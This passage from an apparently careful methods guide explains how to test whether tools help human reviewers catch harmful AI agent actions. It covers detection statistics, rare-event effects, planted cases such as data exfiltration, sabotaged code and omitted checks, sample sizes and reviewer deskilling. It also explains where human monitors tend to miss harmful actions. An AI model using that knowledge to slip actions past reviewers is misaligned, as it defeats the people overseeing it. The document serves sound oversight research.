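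Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal-detection task, in which people look for signs of a problem among a lot of harmless activity. In such a task, people could miss more rare targets because they get worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or because they want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If *S* is the share of harmful cases they catch and *F* the share of harmless cases they wrongly report, the standard measures are

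ability to tell cases apart = *z*(*S*) − *z*(*F*)

reluctance to raise an alarm = −½[*z*(*S*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' *g* = 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not clearly change (*g* = 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals showed much the same pattern as novices. The estimated shift in reluctance may be too large, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts.

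The mammogram figures fit this only partly. They imply that reluctance rose by 0.44 at work, which by itself would have raised misses from 12% to about 23%. Misses rose to 30%, which would mean the radiologists also became worse at telling cases apart, but 50 cancers are too few to be confident of that.

It is less clear how far these results apply to people reviewing agent actions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, which overseers often never learn. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they applied a category more broadly as real examples became rarer, which is the opposite effect. Deciding whether an agent has overstepped its instructions may be closer to those tasks than to finding a knife in a bag.

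### Reweighting the results

A company can partly correct for an unrealistic mix of cases by weighting decisions about harmful and harmless cases differently. If a share *t* of the test cases are harmful and the real share is *b*, each decision about a harmful case gets a weight of *b*/*t*, and each decision about a harmless one gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *t*). If half the test cases are harmful but only 1% of real cases are, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98.

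Reweighting can change which option looks better. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people judged 80.8% of requests correctly with the summary of consequences and 77.5% with the log. When the results are reweighted so that 1% of requests are harmful, the figures are 85.7% with the summary and 87.3% with the log, because people with the summary refused two more of the 120 harmless requests. That difference could easily be chance, but reweighting gives it far more influence on the result than the ten extra harmful requests they also refused.

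A test therefore needs plenty of harmless cases as well as harmful ones. People with the summary refused 17 of 120 harmless requests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. If 1% of requests are harmful, that range means roughly 90 to 210 wrongly refused requests per 1,000.

Reweighting changes how much each decision counts, but it can't show how people would have decided if harm had been rarer. Suppose people using the summary became more reluctant to refuse requests, to the same degree that the radiologists became more reluctant to report cancers. They would then stop about 60% of harmful requests instead of 76%, and refuse about 7% of harmless ones instead of 14%.

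It also can't correct for what people learn about the tool during the test. The tool in the previous section flags 80% of harmful actions and 8% of harmless ones. If half the test cases are harmful, 91% of its flags are right, so reviewers learn to trust them. If 1% are harmful, only 9% of its flags are right, and reviewers may soon start ignoring them. A test with half harmful cases could make the tool look much more helpful than it would be in real work.

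A realistic mix takes far longer. To show each person six harmful cases at a 1% base rate, the company needs 600 decisions per person, or almost six hours at 35 seconds each. At 5%, it needs 120 decisions, or about 70 minutes. A sensible compromise would be to run the main test at around 5% and give a smaller group the realistic 1% rate, to see how much their decisions change.

### Are planted cases like real ones?

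Airports have the most experience with planted cases. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener caught the threat, and the screener soon learns that it was fake. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

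Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), but some look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from a European airport where the detection rate was 88%. After correcting for oversampling missed images, they found that 34% of images had a visible fault or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag or suitcase.

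Detection rates for planted threats may therefore overstate how well screeners find real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%, compared with 10% to 20% for threats planted through threat image projection. The figures come from different tests, so realism probably explains only part of the gap.

A company's test might have a similar fault if a planted command is written in an unusual style or is unrelated to what the agent was doing. In Anthropic's test, a planted command replaced the text of a genuine prompt, so some commands may have looked out of place, yet testers still approved most of them. Before the main test, the company could ask a few reviewers to guess which actions are planted. If the reviewers can identify the planted actions without judging whether they are harmful, the company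 should rewrite those actions.

Planted cases also make people more alert, but perhaps only to similar cases. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for a rare T or O among similar letters. Adding trials with a known target helped people find that target in the ordinary trials. When all the added trials contained one of the letters, people found that letter more often but were no better at finding the other.

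If the company planted only attempts to send data outside, its reviewers might get better at catching those but not at noticing sabotaged code. Both groups would see the same planted cases, so the comparison would still be fair, but the result might not apply to other kinds of harm. The company should plant several kinds of harm and save at least one kind for the end of the test, to check whether the tool helps reviewers with a kind they haven't practised catching.

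The test cases should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. An agent that skips a required check could be similarly hard to catch. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Similarly, a company that bases its cases only on incidents it has already noticed won't know how they compare with the errors it has missed.

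### How many people?

The number of people depends mainly on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Hossain and colleagues' participants approved 32.5% of harmful requests with the log and 24.2% with the summary. Suppose a new test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference this large if it is real, with significance at the 5% level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, the number of decisions about harmful cases in each group is

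*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives about 460 decisions per group, if all of them are independent.

In practice, decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each person judges *m* harmful cases and two of their decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, researchers multiply the number of decisions by the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With six harmful cases per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5. The test then needs 690 decisions, or 115 people, per group, whereas Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per group. By the same calculation, their experiment had about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference they observed, and could reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 percentage points.

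The next table shows how many people each group needs for other assumptions.

| Correlation between one person's decisions | 6 harmful cases each | 12 harmful cases each | 24 harmful cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 101 | 65 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 115 | 81 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 192 | 165 | 152 |

Sanders and colleagues used the first value, 0.063, to adjust for clustering in some of the trials they reviewed. The figure is typical of studies of health care delivery, so it may be too low for repeated decisions by one reviewer. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation. When the correlation is high, giving each person more cases barely reduces the number of people needed.

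Few companies have 230 reviewers for a test. The number needed falls to about 138 if each person judges three harmful cases with the tool and three without it, because comparing reviewers with themselves removes differences in how strict they are. This assumes that the tool helps everyone by a similar amount and that using it doesn't affect later work without it.

A test needs far fewer people to detect a large effect. The invented directive tool in the previous section raised the share of harmful actions stopped from 40% to 70%, and ten reviewers per group would be enough to detect that increase. If each of the company's 40 reviewers saw one planted case a week for eight weeks, the test would reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. That is big enough if 20 points is the smallest improvement that would justify the tool's cost.

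Adding more people can't make up for having too few cases. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who fixed a hidden fault in an agent's code ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. A test with six planted cases and 1,000 people would measure the tool's effect on those six precisely, but it could still be wrong about other harmful actions. It would be better to write 50 or 60 cases and give each reviewer a random selection.

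### Who should take part?

The participants should be the people who will use the tool, or people with similar skills. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which suggests knowing the subject matters more than being used to the technology.

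Whether a tool helps can also depend on the user's skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after they used software that highlights polyps (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before using the software and 39.5% while using it. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3% and 26.7%. A company with both new and veteran reviewers should therefore randomise within each group and, if it wants a separate answer for each, make sure both groups are large enough to give one.

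Volunteers may have unusual attitudes to AI. In the experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (2025) mentioned earlier, 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels. Their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did, and sceptics caught more of the AI's mistakes. If mostly enthusiasts volunteer, the test may exaggerate over-reliance or miss the colleagues who would ignore the tool. The company should include everyone who does the job if it can, and otherwise ask people about their attitudes to AI before the test starts.

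### How long should the test last?

People may use a tool differently after a few weeks than on the first day. They get better at the task with practice, and in the fact-checking study the benefit of showing evidence had largely disappeared among practised raters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The feedback may have helped more than the practice, but in either case a one-hour test would have measured participants while they were still improving.

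Alertness can also fade quickly. Participants in the same study fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a fault-free task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a test full of obvious problems would keep people more watchful than usual. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most missed rare targets to lapses of attention, which are probably more common during routine work than in a short experiment.

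Boredom takes longer to appear. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. Late in the study, the researchers added a filter for choosing which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting. They also added a way to share cases with other tutors, which the tutors valued, but the tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered.

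Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study can't show whether boredom made them worse at oversight. The interface also changed during the study, which makes it hard to know which later differences came from time and which from the new features. A company running a long test should keep the interface fixed, or introduce changes for only a random half of reviewers.

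Loss of skill could take even longer to appear. A reviewer who relies on flags for a year may become worse at spotting what the tool misses and at doing the job when the tool is down. In a survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced polyp-detection software. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors were experienced. Because the study compared two different periods, changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

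The Norwegian trial found no such loss. Experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and 27.2% after it was gone. The odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), while the Polish study's was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is still possible. The studies counted different kinds of growth, and neither had a comparison group that never used AI. Loss of skill is a real possibility, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is likely.

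A company can test for this better than either study did, because it can randomise. After reviewers have used the tool for several months, the company could switch it off for a few sessions and compare them with colleagues who never had it. A reasonable plan would be a short first test to see whether the tool helps at all, followed by three to six months of ordinary work with occasional planted cases. If the benefit is much smaller in the last month than in the first, the later figure is the better guide to the benefit the company can expect.

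### When should the company test again?

An update to the agent can make an old result unreliable, as can a new screen or flagging threshold. A new model may make mistakes that are harder to see, or explain its actions more persuasively, and planted cases based on the old model's behaviour won't include such mistakes or explanations. The company should write new cases based on the new model's mistakes and try them on a small group.

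Continuing to plant cases after the test helps the company notice when something has gone wrong. If reviewers normally stop 70% of planted actions, the company needs about 90 cases before an update and 90 after it to reliably detect a fall to 50%. If 40 reviewers each see one planted case a week, collecting 90 takes less than three weeks. Such a fall wouldn't show whether the tool was responsible, but it would be a good reason to compare decisions with and without the tool again.

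### What if the test finds no difference?

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the tool makes no useful difference, or that the test was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish these. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the interval for the summary's effect compared with the log included both a large benefit and a small harm, so we can't conclude that the summary doesn't help.

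The Norwegian trial was more conclusive for experienced doctors using the software. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped for an improvement of five percentage points. The odds ratio was 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12), and the top of that interval corresponds to an improvement of only about two points. So the software almost certainly didn't give these doctors a five-point improvement, unless something else made polyps harder to find while they had it.

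That conclusion comes from the interval. The trial's planned size would have been a poor guide to it. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase. The plan was for 688 per phase in each experience group, which is enough only if the two groups are combined. But the experienced doctors actually did more than 1,000 per phase.

Another possibility is that too few reviewers used the tool. If only 40% of them open it, and it reduces their harmful approvals by 8.3 points, the average reduction across the group is 3.3 points. Detecting an effect 2.5 times smaller takes about 2.5² times as many people, so the test would need about 720 people per group instead of 115. Sanders and colleagues recorded whether each trial expected doctors to use the prediction rule or left it up to them, and treated actual use as a separate outcome. The company should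 also measure use as an outcome, from its usage logs.

The company's next step depends on which explanation fits. If few reviewers opened the tool, the company should find out why and fix the problem before testing again. If reviewers used the tool but the interval is wide, the company should keep the test running with more people or more cases. If they used it and the interval rules out any worthwhile improvement, the company should drop the tool unless it saves enough time to be worth keeping.
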